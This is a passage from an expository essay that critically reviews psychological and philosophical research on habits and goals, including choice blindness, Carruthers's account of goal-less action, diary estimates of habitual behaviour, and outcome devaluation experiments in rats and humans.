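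Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested this with a map. Participants watched an agent take the shortest available route from work to home, either twice or eight times. Then a new shortcut opened, and they predicted which way the agent would go. Someone who considers only the agent's goal should predict the shortcut however often the agent has used the old route. Most of the 264 participants did predict it, but fewer did so after eight trips (86%) than after two (94%).

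The participants may have underestimated habit. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of a virtual maze in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. That was a different task, though, and people can overlook a shortcut for reasons other than habit. When the participants in the map experiment learned that the agent had ignored the shortcut, many did think of habit, with 43% using words such as "routine" or "autopilot" to explain it after two trips and 57% after eight. These figures also include explanations with words such as "always" and "familiar", which don't necessarily refer to habit.

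Mentioning habit made people more willing to predict it. In a follow-up, participants estimated how likely a commuter called Bob was to miss the shortcut after 5 to 100 days on his old route. When participants were told that Bob might have formed a habit, their estimates rose with the number of days and levelled off at around 50%, but the estimates hardly rose when the instructions left out the word "habit".

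Observers thought of habit much more readily when the action was turning a door knob. In this story, a man starts a new job and learns that his office door will stick if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted what he would do on a scale from 0 (definitely the wrong way) to 100 (definitely the right way). Their average answer was 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise. They also allowed for the conditions under which habits tend to take over. When his habit was to turn knobs counter-clockwise, the average was 33 if he was rushing to a meeting and 64 if he hesitated before turning the knob. Participants were also more likely to expect the mistake when he had a lot on his mind.

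Another group read that the man had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office all day. When they read that his knobs at home turned that way, 32 of 41 participants attributed the mistake to habit, eight called it an accident and one thought he had wanted to trap his colleague. Participants also blamed him less when he had the habit. Ordinary people clearly have a concept of habit and use it sensibly to explain mistakes and assign blame.

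This does not show that people use habit as an explanation often enough. The only goal participants could choose was an absurd one, trapping a colleague. They could not answer that the man wanted to open the door and turned the knob as he always did. In all the stories, the habit also gets in the way of what the person wants. When a habit works, as it does for the driver from Monday to Friday, nothing draws attention to it. Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute behaviour to habit too rarely, but say that their data cannot show whether this is so, because they did not measure how often someone in Bob's position would act out of habit.

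### Reasons for one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued that people often do not know what caused them to act, even though they know what they were thinking. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation usually rely on a general theory of why someone would make such a choice, as an observer would.

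Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only about 13% of these trials. Otherwise they generally explained why they preferred the face in front of them, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice the switch choice blindness. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation.

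The psychologist Nick Chater draws a much broader conclusion from such findings in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people improvise their motives, guided by what they have thought and done before, and have no hidden store of motives to discover. One of his examples is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Because she is fictional, there is no fact about her motive beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks a real Anna who survived would be in much the same position, and that any explanation she gave would be one more interpretation of what she had done.

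In both experiments, however, the researchers had given the participants a goal. The shoppers were trying to find the best stockings, and the people looking at photographs were trying to pick the more attractive face. They were wrong about why they had ended up with a particular option. So the experiments show that people can invent reasons, but not that they act without goals. Chater's theory also allows for goals. If Anna improvises a wish to leave Moscow and then uses it to choose a train, the wish is a goal, even though it did not exist an hour earlier. Improvised motives are a problem mainly for psychologists who think of goals as lasting features of a person.

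### Coffee, tennis and a bear

In *Illusions of Intentionality*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2025) argues that the belief-desire model does not fit several kinds of everyday action. He claims that habits, very fast skilled actions and actions caused directly by emotion do not result from a decision based on what the person believes and wants, and so have no goal of the kind people report. People overlook this because the mental faculty that interprets other people's behaviour also interprets their own. It supplies a belief and a desire so smoothly that the explanation feels like a memory.

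Carruthers gives the example of someone who, out of habit, comes down to the kitchen every morning, takes the grinder and the beans from the cupboard, and makes coffee. When she first did this, she wanted coffee and knew that she had to grind the beans. Now the sight of the kitchen sets off the whole sequence. If asked, she will still say that she ground the beans because she wanted coffee, but Carruthers thinks she is wrong, because she had no such goal, conscious or unconscious. He adds that people notice their habits only when something goes wrong, as when someone goes into the bathroom on a gloomy afternoon for some nail scissors, switches on the light, and finds herself brushing her teeth.

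The tennis example depends on timing. A professional's first serve often travels at more than 125 miles an hour, and the ball has to cover the 78 feet of the court and about 12 more to reach a receiver standing behind the baseline. At a constant speed, that takes

90 feet ÷ 183 feet per second ≈ 0.49 seconds.

Carruthers says it takes almost that long to become conscious of what we see. The receiver must therefore choose between forehand and backhand, and begin the stroke, before he consciously sees where the ball is going. According to Carruthers, a separate, faster visual system guides the movement. Afterwards the receiver says he saw the ball coming to his backhand and decided to hit it across the court.

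The arithmetic is right, but it ignores air resistance and the bounce, which both slow the ball, so the receiver has somewhat longer. Estimates of how long a sight takes to become conscious also vary, and many are well below half a second. Carruthers's argument allows for some error in these times, however, because the player has to start his stroke well before the ball arrives. It is plausible that he often commits to a forehand or a backhand before he could have consciously chosen it.

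In the last example, a bear comes out from behind a bush and a hiker turns and runs. He says afterwards that he was desperate to get to safety. On Carruthers's account, an emotion begins with an unconscious judgement of how some event matters to the person. That judgement simultaneously arouses the body, makes the event seem good or bad, and produces an urge to move. The urge leads to action unless something inhibits it, and a strong urge can lead to action before anything can inhibit it. The hiker ran because of the urge, and he added the goal of getting to safety later, when he explained why he ran.

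In *Which actions?*, a summary of part of his book *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers rejects the claim that people are passive in skilled and emotional actions. He says these actions involve the self as much as anything else people do spontaneously, though he grants that actions taken after reflection draw on more of a person's beliefs and values. He complains that philosophers of action have studied planned action almost exclusively, partly because they think of human beings as the rational animal. He thinks the ability to learn new skills is at least as distinctively human as planning.

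### Does a false report mean there was no goal?

The tennis player is the weakest of the three examples. Carruthers says that the player's account is false if "see" and "decide" refer to conscious seeing and deciding. That leaves open whether the player had a goal. Before his opponent served, he already wanted to return the ball, and he may have planned to aim at his opponent's backhand. Within the half second of the serve, his trained movements could still depend on that goal, just as the driver's small steering corrections depend on her wanting to stay in lane. A researcher could test this by changing the goal between serves. If the player's coach tells him to hit every return straight down the line, and his returns change accordingly, then a represented outcome is helping to select the stroke, even if he is not conscious of choosing it.

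In the coffee example, Carruthers makes the stronger claim that the woman had no goal, not even an unconscious one. The example does not establish this, because her behaviour would be the same whether she wanted coffee or was only responding to the kitchen. Her report does not settle it either, because she could have invented the goal she mentions or it could be what moved her. To find out, a researcher would have to make her stop wanting coffee. If her doctor told her to give it up and she ground the beans the next morning before she remembered, that would support Carruthers. If she went straight to the kettle for tea, that would count against him. Some psychologists would also say that a habit can serve a goal even when the person does not have that goal in mind.

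The toothbrushing slip is better evidence, because the person did want something else. But like the driver's wrong turn, it does not show whether the light switch triggered the movements directly or briefly revived the goal of getting ready for bed. It also does not show what controls her brushing on an ordinary night, when her habit and her goal agree.

Carruthers is right that people can explain such actions by a goal whether or not they had one. Their explanations are therefore equally poor evidence for and against the belief-desire model. In choice blindness experiments, people easily give reasons that cannot be the true ones for choices that were secretly switched. But most everyday choices are not switched, and an explanation such as "I wanted coffee" might be correct even if it is a guess.

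### Emotional actions done for nothing further

Philosophers have argued for decades about a related kind of action that is hard to explain by any goal. Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, traces the debate to Rosalind Hursthouse, whose examples include kicking a door that refuses to shut, ruffling a child's hair out of affection, gouging out the eyes in a portrait of someone hated, and rolling in a dead spouse's clothes. Hursthouse called these actions arational. She held that people do them intentionally, and only because an emotion has hold of them, but not to achieve anything. Carruthers, by contrast, would not call an action intentional if an emotion caused it directly.

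Michael Smith, who defends the belief-desire model, replies that the emotion produces a desire to do that very thing. The angry man wants to kick the door, so he has a goal. Peter Goldie suggests that such actions express a wish, which includes something like an imagined goal. Smith's reply saves the model, but if the only goal of kicking the door is to kick it, almost any behaviour could have such a goal, and mentioning it explains very little. For much the same reason, Baum objected to treating the destination of a walk as its cause. Smith's goal does explain a little, though, since a man who wants to kick the door and misses may try again.

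Other philosophers have tried to say how an emotion could move someone without giving them a goal. Sabine Döring thinks the feeling itself has the power to motivate. Andrea Scarantino and Michael Nielsen object that many feelings lack this power, such as the feeling of a ceiling fan blowing air through one's hair. Another proposal is that fear has the function of producing flight. Wiegman replies that the goal of avoiding danger could have the same function, so the proposal does not distinguish fear from that goal.

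Wiegman's own solution is to specify what a goal does. If a goal explains an action, the person must have selected that action because of information that it would bring the goal closer. She should also normally stop once she registers that she has achieved the goal. For example, someone who wants a cold beer goes to the refrigerator if she knows there is beer in it and somewhere else if she knows there is none, and she stops looking when she has one. With an emotion, selecting and stopping can depend on different things. Wiegman suggests that what makes an angry person choose an action may differ from what would make the anger subside, so that no single represented outcome both guides the choice and ends the anger.

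He supports this with experiments on displaced aggression. Researchers provoked half of the participants with difficult anagrams, jarring music and an irritable voice telling them to speak up. Later, for half of each group, an assistant made some reading mistakes and politely reported that the participant had done worse than average. Participants then rated the assistant, believing that the rating would affect his chances of a summer internship. Only those who had experienced both the provocation and the assistant's mistakes rated him badly. Participants who wanted to punish poor work should have done so even without the provocation, and it is unclear why those who wanted to recover their standing after being humiliated would have needed the mistakes.

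Wiegman admits that his examples are not conclusive. Anger might create a new goal, to hurt the assistant, that neither event would have created alone. His first condition suggests a way to test this. If participants learn that their ratings will be discarded and that they can hurt the assistant's chances in another way, those with that goal should switch to the other way, while those who are only venting their anger should keep giving bad ratings.

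The same conditions help us judge the hiker's case. When he first jerks away from the bear, he probably has no time to use information about which movement would make him safer, and Carruthers may well be right that an urge produces that movement. But suppose he then runs round a fallen tree, heads for his car because he knows it is unlocked, and stops once he is inside with the door shut. He is now choosing his movements by where they lead, and he stops when he gets there. So "I wanted to get to safety" may be true of all but the first second of his escape.

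## How much of everyday behaviour is habitual?

The best-known estimate is that 43% of what people do is habitual, and a more recent one puts the figure at about two-thirds. William James, whom Carden and Wood (2018) quote in *Habit formation and change*, guessed in 1899 that it was at least 99%. The two modern estimates measure different things, and neither shows that the habitual actions had no goal. They therefore can't establish how often people explain their habits by goals they did not have, as Carruthers claims they do.

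### Almost every day, in the same place

The estimate that 43% of everyday actions are habitual comes from Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*. They gave university students watches that chimed every hour, and at each chime the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking. The students also rated how often they had done the same thing in the past month and how consistently in the same place. An action counted as a habit if a student did it "just about every day" and "usually in the same location". In the first study, 70 students reported one action per chime for a day, and 35% of the actions were habits. In the second, 209 students listed everything they were doing at each chime over two days, and the figure was 43%.

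This definition captures the repetition that produces habits, but not what triggers the action. It counts a student as having a habit if she thinks about her options every evening and always decides to study at her desk, but not someone who goes to the same church every Sunday without thinking about it. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* would count the churchgoing as habitual, because it defines a habitual action as one that a person regularly does whenever she can. By that definition, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as turning off the lights on leaving a room.

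In Wood and colleagues' second study, students were thinking about something other than what they were doing during 51% of habits and 36% of other actions. The difference was larger for watching television and driving, which students sometimes did habitually and sometimes not, so it wasn't simply that habits tend to be easier activities. Frequent repetition in one place seems to reduce the attention an action needs. But a student who worries about a test while driving home still wants to get home, so inattention doesn't show that an action has no goal.

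The 43% partly reflects how students spend their time. Schoolwork made up 32% of the entries in the second study, and only about a third of it counted as habitual, compared with 88% of washing, dressing and similar activities. Without schoolwork, the figure would be about 48%.

### Starting an action and carrying it out

*How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) distinguished two ways habit can affect an action. In habitual instigation, habit selects the action. In habitual execution, habit helps the person carry it out smoothly once she has started. For example, someone may hesitate for an hour before going for a run, then pay no attention to how she moves her legs.

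The researchers sent 105 adults in the UK and Australia six text messages a day for seven days, asking what they were doing. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024), which appears to use the same data, reports that the messages came at random times within six two-hour periods each participant had chosen. Participants had 30 minutes to reply, and replied to 3,755 of a possible 4,410 messages.

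Rebar and colleagues classed 65% of the actions as habitually instigated and 88% as habitually executed. Exercise was more often habitually instigated than other actions, but less often habitually executed. A person may go to the gym after work without deciding to, but still have to concentrate on the workout.

To measure instigation, the researchers asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether the decision to act was something "I did automatically" and something "I did without thinking", then averaged the two ratings. McLaurin and colleagues report a mean of 4.34, close to the middle of the scale. To get a percentage, however, Rebar and colleagues had to divide the actions into habitual and non-habitual, a division that the website Silicon Canals calls crude.

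The result could depend heavily on the cut-off. If the scores followed a bell curve with the reported mean and standard deviation (1.85), just over 60% of actions would score 4 or more, but only about 40% would score 5 or more. Real scores on a seven-point scale will not fit the curve exactly, but a stricter cut-off could lower the two-thirds estimate to near the 2002 figure.

The 88% figure is even less informative, because an action counted as habitually executed if habit helped with any part of it, and almost everything an adult does has some part like this. Silicon Canals gives the example of someone who jogs along an unfamiliar route, watching for the next turn, but still moves her legs without thinking about them.

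Young (2025), in *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?*, reports that Rebar and colleagues thought their 65% figure notable because it was much higher than the earlier 35–43%. But the two studies measured largely different things. Wood and colleagues asked about repetition and place, while Rebar and colleagues asked whether the action felt automatic. Buying a magazine on impulse for the first time could therefore count as habitual in the later study but not in the earlier one. A student who decides every evening to study at her desk could be counted as acting habitually only in the earlier study. The participants also differed. Work, education and volunteering together made up only 22% of the actions in the later study, according to CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025).

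### Habitual and intended

A press release, the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), treats habit and choice as alternatives. But participants also reported whether they had intended each action, and 76% of the actions matched an intention. In fact, 46% of all actions were both habitually instigated and intended. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

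| | Intended | Not intended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitually instigated | 46% | 19% | 65% |
| Not habitually instigated | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

Only about a fifth of the actions were both habitually instigated and unintended, so "two-thirds on autopilot" does not mean that two-thirds of actions lacked a purpose. Some reports, including *Life on autopilot* (2025), put the unintended share at 17%. The difference is probably because Young describes a slightly narrower group, about one sixth of all actions, that were habitual in both senses and did not match a goal.

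The press release also suggests that people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt those that conflict with them. Rebar, in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, gives a plausible reason for this, that people would not make the effort to keep doing things that served no purpose. The 46%, however, is not evidence for it. If habit and intention had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be

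0.65 × 0.76 ≈ 0.49,

or 49%, slightly more than the researchers found. Participants intended about 71% of the actions that habit started (46 ÷ 65) and about 86% of the others (30 ÷ 35). The students in the 2002 research also rated their habits as less important to their personal goals than their other actions, by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Most habits do seem to fit people's goals, but less often than actions that people choose deliberately.

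It is also unclear what participants meant when they said they had intended an action. According to Silicon Canals, they were asked whether they had "a plan or a goal" to do it. Carruthers's coffee drinker could truthfully answer that she plans to have coffee every morning and that she started grinding the beans without thinking. Carruthers could accept both answers and still deny that the plan played any part in why she started. The 76% therefore measures how many actions fitted a goal, not how many were selected by one. The other 24% were not necessarily pointless, since an unintended action can still have a function, as the driver's Saturday turn did.

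### What counts as one action?

If someone asks a driver what she was doing a few minutes ago, she will probably say "driving to work", not "turning left". If she considered taking the train before deciding to drive, the journey was deliberate even if the turn was not. Her movements on the steering wheel were even more automatic. A researcher who counts journeys will therefore find less habit in the same behaviour than one who counts turns.

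Wood and colleagues expected to find more habits when students could list everything they were doing, because someone who can name only one action will probably name the one that needs attention. The rise from 35% to 43% fits this explanation, though the second study also had different participants and lasted longer.

Another problem is that random prompts are more likely to catch actions that last a long time. Suppose a woman spends 50 minutes of an hour writing a difficult letter and the other ten minutes on ten small habitual actions, such as locking the door or rinsing a cup. A random prompt has about a 17% chance of catching a habit, because habits take up ten of her 60 minutes, but they make up ten of her eleven actions, or 91%. Silicon Canals reports that Rebar and colleagues suspected they had missed many very brief habits and so underestimated how common habits are.

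### Can people tell when they act automatically?

Both estimates rely on self-reports, and the later one asks people to report something that, by definition, they did without thinking. *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* warns that asking about an automatic process while it is happening may interrupt it. *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* questions whether the standard questionnaires measure habit, partly because they leave out the cue. It recommends asking whether a person does something automatically in a particular context, since an impulse or a reflex could otherwise be mistaken for a habit.

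People may also be biased against attributing their actions to habit. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied 809 adults who had a chance to help in an online experiment and 112 students who recorded their everyday coffee drinking. In both groups, people's explanations differed substantially from what predicted their behaviour, and habit played a larger part than they recognised. If Rebar's participants had the same bias, they would have reported too few habits and too many intentions. But they could also have reported too many habits, since someone may briefly decide to wash the dishes, forget having decided, and say twenty minutes later that she started without thinking.

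Sleepiness provides a partial check on these reports, because many psychologists expect tired people to rely more on habit. McLaurin and colleagues found that people rated their actions as more habitual when they were sleepier than usual, but the effect was small. Each extra point on a ten-point sleepiness scale went with a rise of 0.14 in the habit score, and these changes in sleepiness explained only 2% of the variation in the scores. Sleepy people may also be doing different things, such as getting ready for bed, or may feel that they are not thinking much about anything.

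### Predicting behaviour from its surroundings

Researchers can study habits without asking people about them by measuring how well context predicts behaviour. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) did this with more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and more than 40 million of hand-washing by hospital staff. For each person, they looked for the features of the context that best predicted the behaviour. They considered a habit formed when the behaviour stopped becoming more predictable, which typically took months for going to the gym and weeks for washing hands.

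Predictable behaviour isn't necessarily habitual, however. A woman who plans to attend a class every Tuesday is as easy to predict as one who goes to the gym automatically on Tuesdays. Buyalskaya and colleagues also found that the more predictable gym-goers responded less to a programme designed to increase attendance. This is consistent with habit making them less sensitive to rewards, but people who already go regularly may also have less room to increase their visits.

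Carden and Wood describe research that used phones to record when people trying to quit smoking were near places that sold tobacco. The more they were exposed to such places, the more likely they were to relapse, even when they reported no craving. This looks like a response to a cue, although a nearby shop also makes cigarettes easier to buy.

### Changing the surroundings

If a familiar place triggers a habit, moving somewhere else should weaken it. In a field experiment that Carden and Wood report, researchers gave information promoting 25 environmentally friendly behaviours to more than 800 households, half of which had recently moved. The information had more effect on households that had moved within the previous three months. Carden and Wood attribute this to the loss of old cues, which meant people had to decide what to do. But moving also changes which options people have and how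 easy they are. Someone who now lives beside a bus stop may take the bus because it is convenient, not because she has lost the cue to drive.

A partial strike on the London Underground in February 2014 disrupted people's journeys for only two days, without changing where they lived or worked. Researchers used 200 million travel-card swipes to compare the routes people took before and after the strike. About 5% of commuters switched to a better route and kept using it.

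Many of these commuters may have wanted the quickest route all along and taken a slower one because they did not know which was quickest, rather than out of habit. The switches were especially common where the Underground map was inaccurate or passengers could not easily judge how fast the trains ran. Habit could still have mattered indirectly, by keeping commuters from trying other routes.

### Stale popcorn and the wrong key

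David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) instead changed the outcome in *The Pull of the Past*, giving people in a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who did not usually eat popcorn at the cinema ate less if it was stale. Those with a strong habit ate about as much either way, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. When people watched music videos in a meeting room, those with the habit also ate less if the popcorn was stale.

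This is much closer to an outcome devaluation test than a diary is, because the researchers made the food worse and measured how much people ate. They did not assign the habits, however, so regular popcorn eaters might have differed in other ways, such as wanting something to do with their hands during the film. But in a second experiment, people with the habit ate less of the stale popcorn when they had to use their non-dominant hand. This is easier to explain if the awkward movement interrupted a practised response than if they only wanted something to do.

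Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, kept the outcome the same and changed which response was correct. Participants put a coloured cover on their front-door key and a different-coloured one on a dummy key that did not open the door. After three or six weeks, they swapped the covers, so the familiar colour now marked the wrong key. They kept a diary during the first and last four days of practice and for four days after the swap, recording what they did first when they came home and how much time, effort and attention it took to choose the key.

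For the 38 people with complete data, choosing the key took less attention by the end of the practice period. After the swap, participants reported that choosing it took more time and effort, and they made more mistakes, such as reaching for the dummy key. Six weeks of practice had no detectably greater effect than three weeks.

Choosing the key took more effort after the swap than at the beginning, when the covers were also new. This suggests that people were slow and clumsy because the old association interfered, not only because the arrangement was new. The evidence from mistakes is weaker, because participants did not make significantly more mistakes after the swap than at the beginning.

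Linnebank and colleagues still relied on diaries, but people can more easily report picking up the wrong key than acting "without thinking". The participants also wanted to open the door both before and after the swap. Someone who reached for the dummy key out of habit was using the wrong means, but she was still trying to get in.

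## Can experiments make people act on habit against their goals?

If the people who ate stale popcorn in the cinema did so out of habit, they had formed that habit long before the study. To test whether practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit, an experimenter has to decide who practises and for how long, and then make the outcome unwanted. Psychologists have done this with rats since the early 1980s. Similar experiments with people have mostly failed to show that more practice makes their actions more habitual, and psychologists disagree about whether the habits did not form or the tests cannot detect them.

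### Rats that press for spoiled food

In an outcome devaluation experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever and counts how often it presses.

The lever delivers no pellets during this test. If it did, a rat that didn't know what the lever produced could still learn to stop, because each unpleasant pellet would weaken the link between the lever and pressing. Without pellets, the rat has to rely on what it already knows. If it presses less, it has presumably combined two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant. All rats press less once food stops coming, so the experimenter also has to compare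 this drop with the drop in pressing for food that is still good.

Adams (1982) found that moderately trained rats pressed less for the spoiled food, but extensively trained rats kept pressing as often as before. The usual explanation is that a stimulus-response association had come to control their pressing.

The effect of extra training is not very reliable, however. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues report in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that other researchers have struggled to reproduce it when food depends on the number of presses. Rats become insensitive to devaluation sooner on an interval schedule, which rewards a press only after some time has passed. They usually stay sensitive if they learn two actions for two different foods. Dickinson suggested that repetition matters because it makes behaviour uniform. A rat that always presses at the same rate no longer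 experiences how the amount of food varies with the amount of pressing.

Rats that are trained for longer also eat more of the food used as a reward. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry and were tested when they were not. Moderately trained rats pressed less if they had eaten the pellets when not hungry before the test, but extensively trained rats did not. A second experiment traced this difference to how much experience the rats had of eating the pellets while hungry. An animal can therefore look inflexible after long training because of what it has learned about the food.

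Two other findings make it hard to dismiss habits in rats altogether. The first concerns the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Rats stop responding to devaluation when researchers disable its inner part, while rats with a habit start responding again when researchers disable its outer part. If overtrained rats kept pressing only because they were confused, disabling part of the brain should not restore their response to devaluation.

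Watson and colleagues consider an experiment by Colwill (1994) some of the most direct evidence for stimulus-response associations. Rats learned to poke their noses into a hole when a light was on and to pull a handle when a tone sounded, both for the same food. Colwill then taught them, without the signals, that pressing a lever produced sucrose and pulling a chain produced a carbohydrate called polycose. She also changed the outcomes of the original actions, so that nose-poking produced sucrose and handle-pulling produced polycose. When she presented the signals again, the light selectively affected lever pressing and the tone selectively affected chain pulling. The light had never accompanied the lever or the sucrose and was connected to them only through nose-poking, so the rats must have associated the light with nose-poking itself. This is evidence that stimulus-response associations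 exist, but it does not show that they can make a rat work for something it does not want.

### One success with snacks

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) adapted the rat experiment for 31 people in a brain scanner. Abstract patterns on a screen showed participants which key would earn M&Ms and which would earn Fritos corn chips. They could press as often as they liked, and a reward became available about every ten seconds. Sixteen participants practised for one day and 15 for three. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and took a short test with the same keys but no rewards.

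After one day of practice, people pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on, but after three days they kept pressing for it. This matched the results with rats, and for almost a decade it was the only published experiment in which longer practice had made people less sensitive to the value of an outcome.

### Five failures

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce the same effect, two of them close copies of the snack experiment.

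| Task | People | Practice compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
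| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

In the shock experiment, participants responded 74% less on average to the signal for the disconnected electrode and only 2% less to the other signal. The amount of practice made no significant difference. The results of the noise experiment were less clear. People with 48 trials per signal seemed somewhat less sensitive to the change than people with four, but people with 96 trials, spread over two days, did not differ from those with four. This pattern is hard to explain if practice steadily builds a habit.

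In the New York snack experiment, the three-day group pressed 8,642 times on average during training and the one-day group 1,897 times, but both groups then reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack to a similar extent. The Amsterdam researchers added a faster test, in which they asked participants which snack they still wanted and told them to press only for that one. Each pattern appeared on the screen 27 times, for 0.8 seconds each time. People pressed about 22 times for the snack they had chosen and about three times for the other, however long they had practised.

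These results are moderate evidence that the extra practice had no effect. In the coin experiment and both snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if practice made no difference to people's sensitivity as if it did. The shock experiment gave only weak evidence of no effect, and the noise experiment gave very weak evidence of an effect.

De Wit and colleagues also mention some differences from Tricomi's original snack experiment. Tricomi's participants were in a noisy scanner, which might have been stressful enough to weaken goal-directed control. They were told only on the first day that they did not have to press if they did not want the food, whereas De Wit's participants were told this every day. Tricomi's one-day group therefore took the test soon after hearing the reminder, and her three-day group took it two days after hearing it, so this delay might explain her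 result as well as the amount of practice does.

Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average, and some took more than 250. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* claims success in its title and attributes earlier failures largely to laboratory conditions. Experimenters usually pack the practice into a few long sessions in an unfamiliar room, while people form everyday habits over weeks or months in familiar places. This is a reasonable objection to treating the failures as evidence about habits in general, but it doesn't support the claim that three days of key-pressing are enough.

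Researchers have also tried changing what the action causes instead of how much people want the outcome. If a person keeps pressing when the reward no longer depends on it, she may be pressing out of habit. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that this test was no better at revealing habits after three days of training.

### A split behind the average

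Two larger studies then repeated the snack experiment. Pool and colleagues (2022) ran it in several laboratories. In *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*, Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), including Elizabeth Tricomi, tested 123 people in a scanner, four times as many as in the original study. This was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before the results were known. The researchers expected to reproduce the original result, partly because the scanner might take up some of the attention that people need to act on their goals. In both studies, people who practised for three days acted no more out of habit than people who practised for one.

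But the averages hid differences between participants. Watson and colleagues report that, in Pool and colleagues' data, about a third of participants pressed much more for the snack they still wanted, while two-thirds pressed about equally for both. Gera and colleagues also found that most people had not adjusted. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task produced habits so effectively that most participants already had one after the first day, which left little room for two more days to make a difference. They also found that people with more worry and other emotional signs of stress were less likely to adjust.

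If this is right, the failure to find an effect of practice means almost the opposite of what it seems to mean. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, a brain-imaging study of 199 people, offers some support. The posterior putamen is part of the striatum, and researchers have linked it to habits. Patterns of activity there during early training predicted who would later fail to adjust to devaluation. Since the activity came first, the test cannot have caused it, but it might still reflect something other than habit, such as how closely people attend to what they are earning. In their own experiment, Gera and colleagues found no changes in the putamen that explained individual differences. Activity in regions associated with goal-directed control was more closely related to those differences.

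### Did people still want the snack?

A simpler explanation is that many of these people were still working for the food. Jan De Houwer and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2018, arguing that psychologists might be overestimating the evidence for human habits. A participant who is full of M&Ms knows she doesn't have to eat the ones she wins. She may want them for later, or think the researchers will be pleased if she wins a lot. De Houwer has made a similar point about the stale popcorn. Regular cinema-goers may think that popcorn completes an evening at the cinema even when it tastes bad, in which case eating it serves a goal.

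Some evidence suggests that people do think ahead in this way. Hogarth and Chase let smokers smoke until they did not want another cigarette, but the smokers kept working for cigarettes, knowing they would soon want one again. Other researchers have found that devaluation works less well when participants can take their winnings home.

Watson and colleagues reply that something other than the current goal must produce slips such as driving to work by mistake. But an old goal that has briefly revived could also produce them, as with the driver at the junction. Answering De Houwer's objection therefore requires an experiment in which participants have no reason to want the devalued outcome.

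Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tried to provide one by using money. They tested 123 students and analysed the results of the 107 who had learned which pattern went with which reward. Participants pressed keys to earn diamonds and gold bars, which counted towards a payment of up to €15. After one or three days of practice, they read on the screen that there was a crisis and that one of the rewards, such as gold, would now reduce their money. They rated how much they liked each reward, then took the test at their own pace without receiving either reward.

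Once again, longer practice made no difference to how far people adjusted. But this time most people pressed much less for the reward that would cost them money. To compare individuals, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used the same score as Pool and colleagues:

score = change in pressing for the valued reward − change in pressing for the devalued reward.

Suppose someone presses three times a second for diamonds and three times a second for gold. After the announcement she keeps pressing for diamonds at the same rate but stops pressing for gold. Her score is 0 − (−3) = 3. Someone who keeps pressing equally for both gets a score of zero. A statistical program then sorts the scores into groups.

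The program put 71 people in a group that was sensitive to the change in value and 36 in a supposedly insensitive one. The sensitive group included 77% of those who had practised for three days and 56% of those who had practised for one, so if anything the extra practice made people more flexible. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think the extra practice helped people understand the task. The result fits poorly with the view of Pool and colleagues, who would expect people to be about equally habitual after one day of practice or three.

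The score is also low for people who press slowly, even if they respond fully to the devaluation. Someone who presses once every five seconds for each reward and then stops pressing for gold altogether scores only 0.2. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the program had classed some people as insensitive even though they never pressed for the devalued reward during the test. Most of the others classed as insensitive had reduced their pressing for it to some extent.

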